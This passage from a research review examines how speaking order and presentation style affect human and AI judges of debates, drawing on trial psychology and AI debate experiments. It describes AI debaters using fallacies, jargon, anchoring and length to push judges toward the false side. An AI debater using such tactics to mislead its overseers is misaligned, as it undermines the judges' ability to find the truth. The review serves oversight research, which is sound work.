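The debate experiments contradict the more pessimistic prediction that hearing both sides only entrenches people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who held a wrong view moved toward the true answer. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges benefited at least somewhat from debate.

Perseverance is a different claim because only part of a belief has to outlast the evidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 35 of the 54 people who started with a wrong answer still gave it after the debate. Some may have accepted a rebuttal and kept the belief anyway, while others may have found the honest debater unconvincing or never understood the argument. The researchers would have needed to know what each judge thought of the rebuttals, as well as which answer they chose, to separate these explanations.

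Many of these beliefs were also too weak to provide a demanding test. The judges' average confidence in their first answers was only 58 out of 100. Across the human experiments, their general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. Someone who guesses that the United States never banned supersonic flights has little reason to keep that answer when a debater gives a date and a reason for the ban.

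The origin of a belief may matter as much as its strength. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues gave their first answer without seeing evidence or having to explain their choice, unlike the students in the firefighter experiment. Rahman and colleagues chose judges with established opinions, but those opinions probably came from many sources, including news reports and personal experience. A debate over a single COVID-19 claim may not address most of those sources, so a sceptic who keeps the same general outlook is not necessarily relying on discredited evidence.

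A closer test would give judges misleading evidence before the debate, with the answer it supported chosen at random. Half of these judges would write an explanation of why that answer made sense, and the honest debater would later show that the evidence was false. A control group would see the debate without the early evidence. If judges given evidence for the false answer still chose it more often than the control group did, the belief would have survived its refutation. Comparing judges who wrote explanations with those who didn't would show whether their own reasoning had helped sustain the belief.

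## Speaking first or last: theory, laboratory studies and trials

A judge with no opinion before a debate may form one while reading the first speech, and then treat the second speech as an attack on it. This would give the first speaker an advantage. But the judge will have read the second speech more recently when deciding, which could favour the second speaker. Psychologists call it primacy when what comes first has more influence, and recency when what comes last does. They have found both, often in similar experiments.

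### Lund's law and the vaporizer trial

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund had students read arguments for and against several propositions, such as the claim that protective tariffs were good for the United States. Some students read the supporting arguments first and others read the opposing ones first. The side they read first changed their opinions more, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion".

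Later results did not support a general law. Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated the experiment in the 1950s and found no consistent advantage for the first side. The encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that some other researchers of the period found primacy, some found recency and some found no effect of order.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) showed that part of the disagreement could come from timing. They used the transcript of a real trial in which the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript into two blocks, one with all the material for the plaintiff and one with the material for the defence. Participants received the blocks in one order or the other, some in a single session and others a week apart. Some gave their opinion straight after the second block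 and others a week later.

Miller and Campbell based their predictions on how people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. An argument has a force of 10 when someone has just heard it, 9 an hour later, 5 after a week and 4.5 after two weeks. The side heard first also gets a 10% bonus.

| Gap between the two sides | Delay before the judgment | Force of the first side | Force of the second side | What Miller and Campbell found |
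|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.9 | 10 | No clear effect of order |
| None | One week | 5.5 | 5 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 5.5 | 10 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 4.95 | 5 | No clear effect of order |

The recency effect was strongest when people had a week to forget the first side and no time to forget the second. When they had forgotten both sides about equally, a small advantage for the first side became visible. Forgetting cannot explain this advantage, because the first side is never the more recent, so some other process must favour the first side.

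Later experiments broadly agree about the effect of delay. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* summarises them as showing recency when people respond soon after the last item, and primacy when they wait long enough. A judge who decides immediately after reading a whole debate matches the first row of the table, where forgetting gives neither side much of an advantage.

### The belief-adjustment model

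Recency can also arise when people forget nothing. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a belief-adjustment model in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. The same opposing evidence has more impact on a stronger belief, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, while supporting evidence has less impact because the belief has less room to rise.

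Let *S* be the current belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let *s* be the strength of the new evidence, also from 0 to 1. The full model includes two numbers for how sensitive a person is to supporting and opposing evidence. When both are 1, the rules are:

- After supporting evidence, the new belief is *S* + (1 − *S*)*s*.
- After opposing evidence, the new belief is *S* − *Ss*.

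Supporting evidence closes a fraction of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and opposing evidence removes the same fraction of the current belief. Suppose a judge starts with a belief of 0.5 in an answer, then reads one argument for it and one against it, each with a strength of 0.4.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support, then attack | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
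| Attack, then support | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

The judge ends up favoring whichever side spoke last, even though the arguments are equally strong and the judge remembers both perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, the order would make no difference. An argument that raises belief from 0.5 to 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. An equally strong argument on the other side has a ratio of 3/7, so the two together leave the judge at 0.5 in either order.

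The size of the effect follows from the same two rules. If the supporting argument has strength *p* and the opposing one has strength *q*, the final beliefs are:

- support, then attack: *S*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *q*)
- attack, then support: *S*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p*

The difference is *pq*, whatever the judge believed at the start. It is 0.16 for two arguments of strength 0.4, as in the table, but only 0.01 for two of strength 0.1, so the model predicts that order will matter most when both sides have strong arguments. Two arguments for the same side leave a doubt of (1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) in either order, so their order should not matter. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, draw the same contrast between conflicting and consistent information in financial decisions.

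*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported experiments that supported these predictions. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training intended to help them with the task did not remove the effect, and practice may not either. In three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned from feedback to tell hostile planes from commercial ones by their route and identification. The order of these two clues still influenced their beliefs.

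No opponent chose the evidence in these experiments. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, 2021) reports a task closer to debate. Two speakers with opposite goals each showed a participant one stick, to suggest that a larger set contained mostly long or mostly short ones. Participants gave more weight to the stick they saw second, including when the two were equally strong evidence for opposite sides.

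The paper was mainly about how weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which the simple model cannot explain. This happens because people assume that a speaker with better evidence would have shown it. Speaking last in a debate would therefore be of little use to someone with only a poor argument.

### When to expect primacy and when recency

Hogarth and Einhorn also tried to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. They considered how complex the task was, how many pieces of evidence people received, and whether people reported a belief after each piece or only at the end. For conflicting evidence, their predictions were:

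| Task | Length of the series | Belief reported after each piece | Belief reported only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short | Recency | Primacy |
| Simple | Long | Tendency toward primacy | Tendency toward primacy |
| Complex | Short | Recency | Recency |
| Complex | Long | Tendency toward primacy | Tendency toward primacy |

People who report a belief after each piece of evidence adjust it each time, which produces recency, as shown above. In a simple task with one judgment at the end, they can start from the first piece and make a single adjustment for the rest, so the first piece counts for more. In a complex task, combining everything at the end is too demanding, so Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to adjust as they go, even if not asked to. In a long series, people tire and respond less to later evidence.

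A series of up to about a dozen pieces of evidence counts as short, and one of 17 or more counts as long. Most debates for human judges would be complex but short, so the model predicts a recency effect whether the judge rates every speech or only gives a verdict.

The prediction for long series has not always held. Robert Pinsker (2011) gave people long runs of favourable company news followed by unfavourable news, or the reverse, and found a recency effect. The prediction for complex tasks with a single final judgment matters more here, and it is also in doubt.

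Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested it on 159 people with a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. The prosecution and defence each had four pieces of evidence. Some participants gave a probability of guilt after every piece, while others gave one only after reading all four pieces from a side.

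Among participants who responded piece by piece, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the verdicts differed too. Among those who read the evidence in sets, the researchers found no effect of order on either measure.

In a second experiment with 93 people, everyone judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a set. The average was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last side was just as fresh in memory as before, so the way people judged it seems to have mattered more than how recently they had read it. But the sample was small, and a rough calculation from the test statistic suggests that the result is still compatible with a recency effect of up to 15 points.

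Participants in the piece-by-piece group also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and their beliefs stayed close to what Bayes' rule gives for those estimates. Since the rule gives the same result in any order, much of the order effect probably came from the estimates rather than from mistakes in combining them. The same evidence seemed stronger or weaker depending on what participants had read before it.

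### How much the judge thinks about the first message

Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener (1994) proposed that the order effect also depends on how carefully people think about the first message. Their participants read two opposing messages, which in one experiment were about nuclear power plants. Primacy was more common among participants who had reason to think the issue would affect them personally, and recency was more common among those who did not.

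The explanation is that people who think carefully about the first message form a strong opinion, which then resists the second. People who barely think about the first message form only a weak opinion, which the second easily changes. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reviews trial experiments, including one with a related result. Saul Kassin and colleagues (1990) showed participants an ambiguous piece of evidence, with a lawyer's explanation either before or after it. Among people who enjoy thinking, the lawyer's explanation had more influence when it came before the evidence; among other people, it had more influence when it came after.

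Richard Petty and colleagues (2001) found that motivated people showed primacy only when they received the two sides as clearly separate blocks. When the information wasn't divided into two sides, more motivated people showed more recency. Debate judges are supposed to think hard, so this seems to predict primacy when each side gives one long speech, which resembles the separate blocks, but not when the sides exchange many short replies. But judges also know that a second speech is coming, so careful ones may wait before forming an opinion.

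### Order at trial

Courts differ on who speaks last. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution then replies. In Germany the defendant has the last word, a rule based on the assumption that the last speaker has an advantage. English rules also allow the defendant to make final representations.

Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli (1972) presented evidence to mock jurors in different orders, varying which side went first and whether each side's evidence went from weak to strong or from strong to weak. The side that went second had a significant advantage in three of the four combinations. Walker and colleagues concluded that a side does best to speak second and to finish with its strongest evidence. The belief-adjustment model can explain the benefit of speaking second but not the benefit of a strong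 finish, because a side's own arguments all point the same way and the model gives the same result for such arguments in any order. Memory or attention must therefore explain why a strong finish helps.

Kristin Costabile and Stanley Klein (2005) varied whether the first or the last witness gave one piece of incriminating evidence. Mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when it came from the last witness. Costabile and Klein attributed the difference to memory, since jurors recalled the evidence better when it came late.

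Other trial experiments found primacy effects. Donald Pennington (1982) found more guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first, and Gary Wells and colleagues (1985) found more acquittals when the defence gave its opening statement early. An early opening statement may help because it lets a lawyer tell jurors how to interpret evidence they have not yet heard. A debater who speaks first can likewise tell the judge how to interpret passages that the opponent will quote later.

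In an older experiment by Chester Insko (1962), mock jurors received a statement from each side. Each statement was either one-sided, covering only its own case, or two-sided, also discussing and dismissing the other side's evidence. Recency appeared when the first statement was one-sided and the second was two-sided. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, primacy appeared if the first statement was two-sided and the second was one-sided. In both cases the side that answered the other had the advantage, so the apparent order effect may largely have been the benefit of refutation.

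### A larger test with fixed evidence

Engel and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving everyone the same facts. Their mock jurors decided whether Hans, an employee, had stolen money from his company's safe. Few people had the access code, and a confident eyewitness placed him at the scene. But someone had also seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach so quickly. Participants saw each fact once and could not go back.

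The first of the two experiments had 221 participants. When the defence evidence came last, 32% convicted, compared with 40% when evidence for the two sides alternated, according to Stetson University's *ORDER AS A FORM OF PERSUASION* (2022). The difference in verdicts was not statistically significant, but the difference in participants' estimates of the probability of guilt was.

The second experiment had 332 participants and added the opposite order. The researchers also asked roughly half of them for a provisional verdict after half of the evidence, and the table shows the results for that group.

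| Order of the evidence | Leaned toward guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Voted guilty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution first, defence last | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed throughout | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Defence first, prosecution last | 12% | 64% | 58% |

Halfway through, most participants who had seen only the prosecution's evidence leaned toward guilty, yet this group was the least likely to convict in the end. Giving a provisional verdict did not entrench it. The order of the evidence had much the same effect on participants who gave no provisional verdict.

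The result contrasts with the experiments on belief perseverance, in which people who had explained their first belief tended to keep it. Engel's participants took a side without having to write a reason for it and knew that more evidence was coming, as is usually the case for debate judges.

This is good evidence of recency, though Engel and colleagues warn against overinterpreting it because some of the smaller comparisons were not statistically significant. It also conflicts with Qiao and Lagnado's finding that order made no difference to people who judged the evidence in sets. Engel's participants received the facts one at a time, which may explain the conflict. They may have adjusted their beliefs after each fact without being asked, as Hogarth and Einhorn expected. Qiao and Lagnado's participants who saw a side's four pieces of evidence together had less reason to do so.

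Early discussion among jurors may have a similar effect. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a mock trial in which some jurors could discuss the case before hearing all the evidence. Evidence presented after these discussions influenced the verdict relatively more than earlier evidence.

### Can the last word be a disadvantage?

German prosecutors demand a particular sentence before the defence recommends its own. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) argue that this order can hurt the defence because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered.

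They found that the prosecutor's demand influenced the defence lawyer as well as the judge. The defence recommended a longer sentence after a high demand than after a low one. Its recommendation therefore failed to balance the prosecutor's, and the prosecutor influenced the judge partly through it.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested whether judges give more weight to the sentencing demand they hear first. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They had 475 law students read a detailed case file about a man who had killed another with a bottle. The file included a demand from each side, and the students then chose a sentence.

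| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

Both demands influenced the sentence, and their order made almost no difference. The sentences varied much more when the demands were far apart, which suggests that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than each student averaging the two demands.

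The students could reread either demand, which may have weakened any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus allowed this deliberately, because real judges have both demands in their notes. Allowing rereading also makes the experiment more informative about debates with a written transcript.

The two sets of results are compatible. Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the defence's demands themselves, so they could not observe a defence lawyer being too modest after a high prosecution demand. They doubt that experienced lawyers would make this mistake and point out that the defence, speaking second, can respond with a lower number. A debater who speaks second can also choose how to respond, but can waste that opportunity by arguing entirely on the opponent's terms, for example by disputing the size of an effect that does not exist.

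Field data from courts cannot settle whether speaking order matters. In records of real German trials, higher demands from either side are associated with longer sentences, but more serious crimes lead to both. And if every trial follows the same order, there is no other order to compare it with.

Contests provide cleaner comparisons, at least for the effect of position. *Save the last dance for me* (2005) reports that scores in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with a performer's place in the running order, whether judges scored each song immediately or waited until the end. Figure-skating scores showed the same pattern. Singers do not rebut one another, so a late position can help even without a chance to answer an opponent.

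### Three advantages of speaking last

Having the last word can give a speaker three separate advantages. Coming last in the sequence helps if the judge adjusts a belief step by step. The speaker may also be able to answer the opponent without being answered, and may be the one the judge remembers best. Trials and experiments combine these advantages in different ways.

| Situation | Comes last | Answers without a reply | Fresher in memory |
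|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Campbell, one week between the sides | Yes | No | Much fresher |
| Engel and colleagues, each fact shown once | Yes | No | Somewhat fresher |
| Imhoff and Nickolaus, printed case file | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Prosecution's final reply in an American trial | Yes | Yes | Somewhat fresher |
| Last speech in a sequential written debate | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Lower speech on the page in the last round of a simultaneous written debate | Yes | No | Hardly |

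Nearly all the experiments kept the content fixed and changed its order, so they measured the effects of position and memory. They did not test the advantage that trial lawyers probably care about most, which is the chance to respond to the opponent. The last speaker can choose which points to attack, concentrate on the weakest one and leave the judge with an objection that nobody answers.

This advantage may be large, since an unanswered attack did far more damage than an answered one in the Dubai experiment. Swapping the order of two finished speeches would not reveal it, because the second speaker had already seen the first speech when writing its own.

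The advantages of speaking last also have different remedies. A transcript makes up for a judge's poor memory but does not let the first speaker reply. Simultaneous speeches take away the final reply, although the judge still has to read one of them last.

### A short written debate with an immediate verdict

If a judge reads a short debate with simultaneous speeches, can look back at any part of it, and gives a single verdict at the end, memory should matter little. Reading order may still matter, because the subject is probably unfamiliar and a judge who reads one speech at a time may adjust their opinion after each. The most likely result is a small advantage for the side read last.

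The experiments suggest that the side speaking last wins roughly 50% to 62% of the time. In the table from Engel and colleagues, the side whose evidence came last won 67% of the verdicts when it was the defence and 58% when it was the prosecution, an average of about 62%. Going last gave no clear advantage, which corresponds to 50%, in the experiments by Imhoff and Nickolaus or among Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged evidence in sets. The debate described here more closely resembles those experiments, so the figure seems more likely to be near 50% than 62%. It should be higher if the judge has to report a belief after every speech. If the judge cares about the subject and reads one long speech from each side, the first speech could have the advantage instead.

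In a sequential debate, the last speaker should have a larger advantage than position alone would give, because the opponent cannot answer the final reply. That advantage depends on having a good reply to make, since a weak one may convince the judge that the speaker has nothing better.

If the order were random, position alone would lower average accuracy only slightly. In the running example, about 60% of judges choose the true side when neither debater has an advantage. If coming last helped as much as it did in Engel's experiment, about 71% would be right when the honest debater came last and 47% when it came first, for an average of 59%. If the effect were smaller, so that 55% of judges chose the side read last when the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, those figures would be about 65% and 55%.

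## Speaking order and presentation style in AI debates

The trial experiments suggest that the side speaking last should have a small advantage. Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, found instead that people judging AI debates were much more accurate when the true side spoke first. But they designed their experiment to study rhetorical style, and its results on style are easier to interpret than its result on order.

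### Four mysteries and four styles

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. The judges saw only the debate. Each side spoke three times, first to describe the events, then to make its accusation and finally to rebut the other side. The debaters could choose and interpret facts from the story but could not invent any.

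The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker organises its case around facts from its own opening.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker relies on a reasoning error, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- **Jargon:** the speaker uses legal or forensic language that adds no reasoning.
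- **Length:** the speaker uses more words and adds a supporting reason.

The researchers gave each style to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, with two versions of each. This made 16 rewritten debates per story and 68 debates in all. They excluded people who read too fast or failed a question about the story, which left 369 judges. Each judged one debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus for identifying the culprit.

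| Side using one of the styles | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The main result, half the difference between the last two rows, is a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using the style (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The published percentages also imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used one of the styles and about 43% of the time when the false side did. The styles had little effect on average accuracy, as in the invented example in the first section. Judges were right 51.5% of the time across all the rewritten debates and 51.4% of the time in the ordinary ones. They did barely better than guessing even without the styles, perhaps because the researchers had chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty.

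In the table, judges chose the first speaker much less often than in ordinary debates when the second speaker used a style, but no more often when the first speaker used one. The 72 judges of ordinary debates may have favoured the first speaker unusually strongly by chance, or the styles may have helped the second speaker more, which the average of 8.6 points would hide.

The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each style, and there was no evidence that the four differed. The estimate for length is hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra reason, and judges may have responded to that rather than to the number of words. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, adding evidence was one of the more reliable ways to persuade people.

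### Screened debates and opponents who could not respond

Liu and colleagues first tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept a rewrite only if at least one AI judge switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points measure the effect of rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, not how often ordinary debates mislead people. A debater that used jargon or long speeches without this screening might gain less, while one trained on many verdicts might gain more.

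The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not tell the judge that a choice between two explanations was false or that a technical term meant nothing. In the experiments on stealing thunder, a lawyer's tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out. Capable debaters could likewise point out these styles, so the experiment may overstate how well the styles would work against an opponent who could respond.

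### Did judges notice the styles?

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether they had noticed any biased debating. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% of the judges of rewritten debates correctly identified the side using the style, and 11% identified the style.

The judges who called the correct side biased had chosen it less often than the other judges (48% against 63%). Noticing a style may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

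These judges were also no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). This would be expected even if noticing the style protected them from speakers who were wrong, because the same distrust could lead them to reject speakers who were right. Judges need to assess a speaker's evidence separately from its style, which is harder than learning to distrust the style.

Experience did not help either, since judges who said they were familiar with the style in their debate followed it as often as those who were not. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, but in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confident verdicts were more accurate. Their debates were about science and technology, and the innocent suspects in the Brown debates may have been unusually likely to lead judges into confident mistakes.

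The researchers also examined 242 written explanations of verdicts. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. Most of this difference came from one story, so it is weak support for telling judges to focus on physical evidence. In the necklace mystery, where the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. In the quarterback mystery, those who relied on it did slightly worse (63% against 76%). Overall, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using a style about as often as other judges did.

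### Did speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates alone, the figures were 75% and 32%. Either difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance if each judge's verdict were independent evidence about order.

But the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories, and always second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and one pair may simply have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy in the four stories was:

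| Story | Position of the true side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% |
| School trophy | Second | 51% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% |

If order made no difference and the researchers had picked at random the two stories in which the true side spoke first, there would still be a one-in-six chance that those were the two easiest of the four. Testing more judges on the same four debates would not reduce this uncertainty.

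Liu and colleagues also report that judges chose the side using a style more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). This difference reflects the same general preference for the first speaker, whom judges chose in about 61% of all 369 verdicts, so it is not separate evidence.

The AI judges' verdicts give one reason to doubt that the difficulty of the stories explains everything. The six AI judges also read the four ordinary debates and chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%), compared with 71% for people. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the two stories where the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 on the two where it spoke second, so the first pair was not easier for them. But the models may have made similar mistakes, or had their own preference for the last speaker, so this is only weak evidence of an order effect in people.

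If the effect is real, it contradicts the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency in a short and complex task like this one. The judges could look back at earlier turns, so forgetting cannot explain much of the effect. A better explanation is that the judges had not read the story, and the first speaker gave them their first account of it, using facts that favoured its own side. A judge who first hears about the marks on the carpet may then see the other suspect's large coat pockets as a distraction. Similarly, Wells and colleagues found that the defence does better when it gives its opening statement early.

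The second speaker at Brown also had less of an advantage than the last speaker in a real sequential debate. The researchers had planned each side's main points beforehand, and each rebuttal answered the opponent's planned accusation rather than its actual wording, so the second speaker had little opportunity to adapt its final speech to what the first had just said. An advantage for the first speaker here could still become an advantage for the last speaker in debates where the final speech can respond to what the opponent actually said.

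### AI judges and the last speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an AI judge favoured the second speaker. Four AI models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The debates were sequential, with three turns per side. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates, with each model speaking first in half of them. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates.

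First speakers may have lost partly because they chose positions that the judge already tended to reject. The first speaker chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, and the second had to defend the other. The researchers had written these descriptions to conflict with the first speaker's own beliefs, and the models often chose a position to suit the judge described. But the actual judge never saw the description and had instructions to be objective. It gave the same answer in 86% of the debates on a typical question, regardless of who was speaking.

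Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, provide a cleaner test. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates written by people on an online debating site, where an audience had also voted. For one test they selected 1,300 debates so that the side speaking last had won exactly half of the audience votes. GPT-3.5 chose that side in 63% to 67% of its verdicts, depending on how the two sides were labeled. GPT-3.5 therefore favored the last speaker more than the audience did. GPT-4 showed the same tendency, though both models are now old.

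They also found that GPT-3.5 tended to choose whichever side the question listed second, and that it preferred the label "B" to "A". An experimenter who always calls the second speaker B and lists B second cannot distinguish these two preferences from each other or from an effect of speaking order.

In a larger set of 6,058 debates from the same website, the last speaker won the human audience's vote 67.5% of the time. Unlike the second speaker at Brown, these speakers could answer anything their opponents had written. But the last speaker usually opposed the motion, and people may have agreed to oppose only motions they expected to defeat. The winner the audience chose also may not have been right.

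The first speaker has an advantage in a different kind of AI debate. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had two weaker AI models and a stronger one take turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, with the majority deciding the final answer. The stronger model had more influence when it spoke first. But these models, unlike debaters with assigned sides, could change their answers, so the later ones may have gone along with the first.

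Xu and colleagues distinguish the order in which speakers make their arguments from the order in which someone reads them. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged views the models had written independently and found that the later views had more influence.

### Can AI judges stand in for people?

AI judges are much cheaper than human judges, so researchers can use them to test thousands of debates. This helps only if AI and human judges respond similarly.

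*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 AI models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Some of the larger models agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. But the strong models generally gave lower scores and distinguished more sharply between good and bad speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating, while its average for speeches by expert human debaters was about 4, close to the human rating.

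This supports using AI judges to sort good speeches from bad ones. It provides little evidence about how they respond to rebuttals or speaking order, because Sternlicht and colleagues used only opening speeches. Agreement about quality also doesn't show that AI judges and people will make the same mistakes about which side is right.

AI judges can also respond differently to the same debates. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

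Styles that swayed at least one AI judge in the screening at Brown also swayed people on average, so the AI judges helped the researchers find tactics worth testing. But in the ordinary debates, the same models favored the second speaker, while people favored the first. Researchers who had used only AI judges would have wrongly predicted that people favor the second speaker.

### What simultaneous turns and swapped transcripts remove

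When debaters take turns simultaneously, neither gets the extra reply that comes with speaking last, but the order in which judges read the speeches still has an effect. Researchers can balance that effect by reversing the order of the speeches within each round and giving the two versions of the transcript to different judges, as Carro and colleagues did.

Researchers cannot swap a sequential transcript in this way, because the second speaker's replies would appear before the claims they answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* instead used new debates in which the other model opened. Each model then has the last word equally often, but in any single debate one side still speaks last.

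| Source of advantage | Simultaneous turns | Swapped transcripts of simultaneous debates | Sequential debates with alternating openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final reply the opponent cannot answer | Neither side has it alone | Neither side has it alone | Balanced across debates, but present in each |
| Position on the page | Remains | Balanced across judges, but present for each | Balanced across debates, but present in each |
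| Presentation style | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Swapping the speaking order balances out its effect on average accuracy, but each verdict is still affected by the order the judge read. Suppose, as in the previous section, that judges are right 65% of the time when they read the true side last and 55% of the time when they read it first. Their average over both versions is 60%. An AI model can judge both versions without remembering the first, but a person cannot, so each debate needs two human judges.

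Developers could then keep only the debates on which the two judges agree. If the judges make their mistakes independently, they will agree about 52% of the time and be right in about 69% of those cases. Nearly all of this gain comes from having a second judge, since two judges with no order bias and an accuracy of 60% would do equally well. Agreement also does not protect against a style that misleads both judges.

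### How to settle the order question

The first step could be to rerun the Brown debates with the order of the speeches in each stage reversed. Because the researchers planned each side's points in advance, most of the speeches should still make sense in the other order. If the 22-point difference is entirely an effect of order, a study with about 150 judges, half reading each version, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the difference instead comes from one story being harder than the other, accuracy on each story should stay about the same after the swap.

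A general answer would need many more questions, because the order effect may depend on the story. Researchers could write simultaneous debates on at least a hundred questions and randomly choose which side each judge reads first. Comparing verdicts on the same debate in both orders would control for differences in difficulty. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 65% versus 55%, would take about 750 judges giving one verdict each.

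To measure the value of the final reply, researchers would also need to run sequential debates on the same questions as the simultaneous ones, with the true side speaking first in half of them. Any order effect in the simultaneous debates would come from reading order alone. Any additional advantage for the last speaker in the sequential debates would come from seeing and answering the opponent's speech. Measuring that advantage precisely would require even more judges.

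Some judges in both formats could also read a neutral summary of the facts before the debate. If first speakers do better only without the summary, they probably benefit from being the first to describe what happened.

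## Jurors, opposing experts and cross-examination

Jurors do much the same job as the judge of an AI debate. They know less about the case than the lawyers and witnesses, they hear each side attack the other, and they must reach a verdict. Psychologists have studied jurors for decades, but mostly to find out what makes a side win. To test whether jurors can tell a strong case from a weak one, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether jurors notice, or give them a task with a known answer.

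### One presenter or two

The legal scholar Lon Fuller argued that hearing two advocates keeps a decision-maker from settling too soon on a familiar explanation. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind (1972) tested this on college students, who decided whether a man had acted in lawful self-defence during a tavern brawl. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that his use of force was justified and half that it was not. In the adversarial version, one person at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements and another at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all 50, still in two blocks.

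The researchers had biased half of the students by reading them cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful. These students found the man guilty more often when one person read everything than when two people did. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts. Among students without the bias, the number of presenters made no significant difference.

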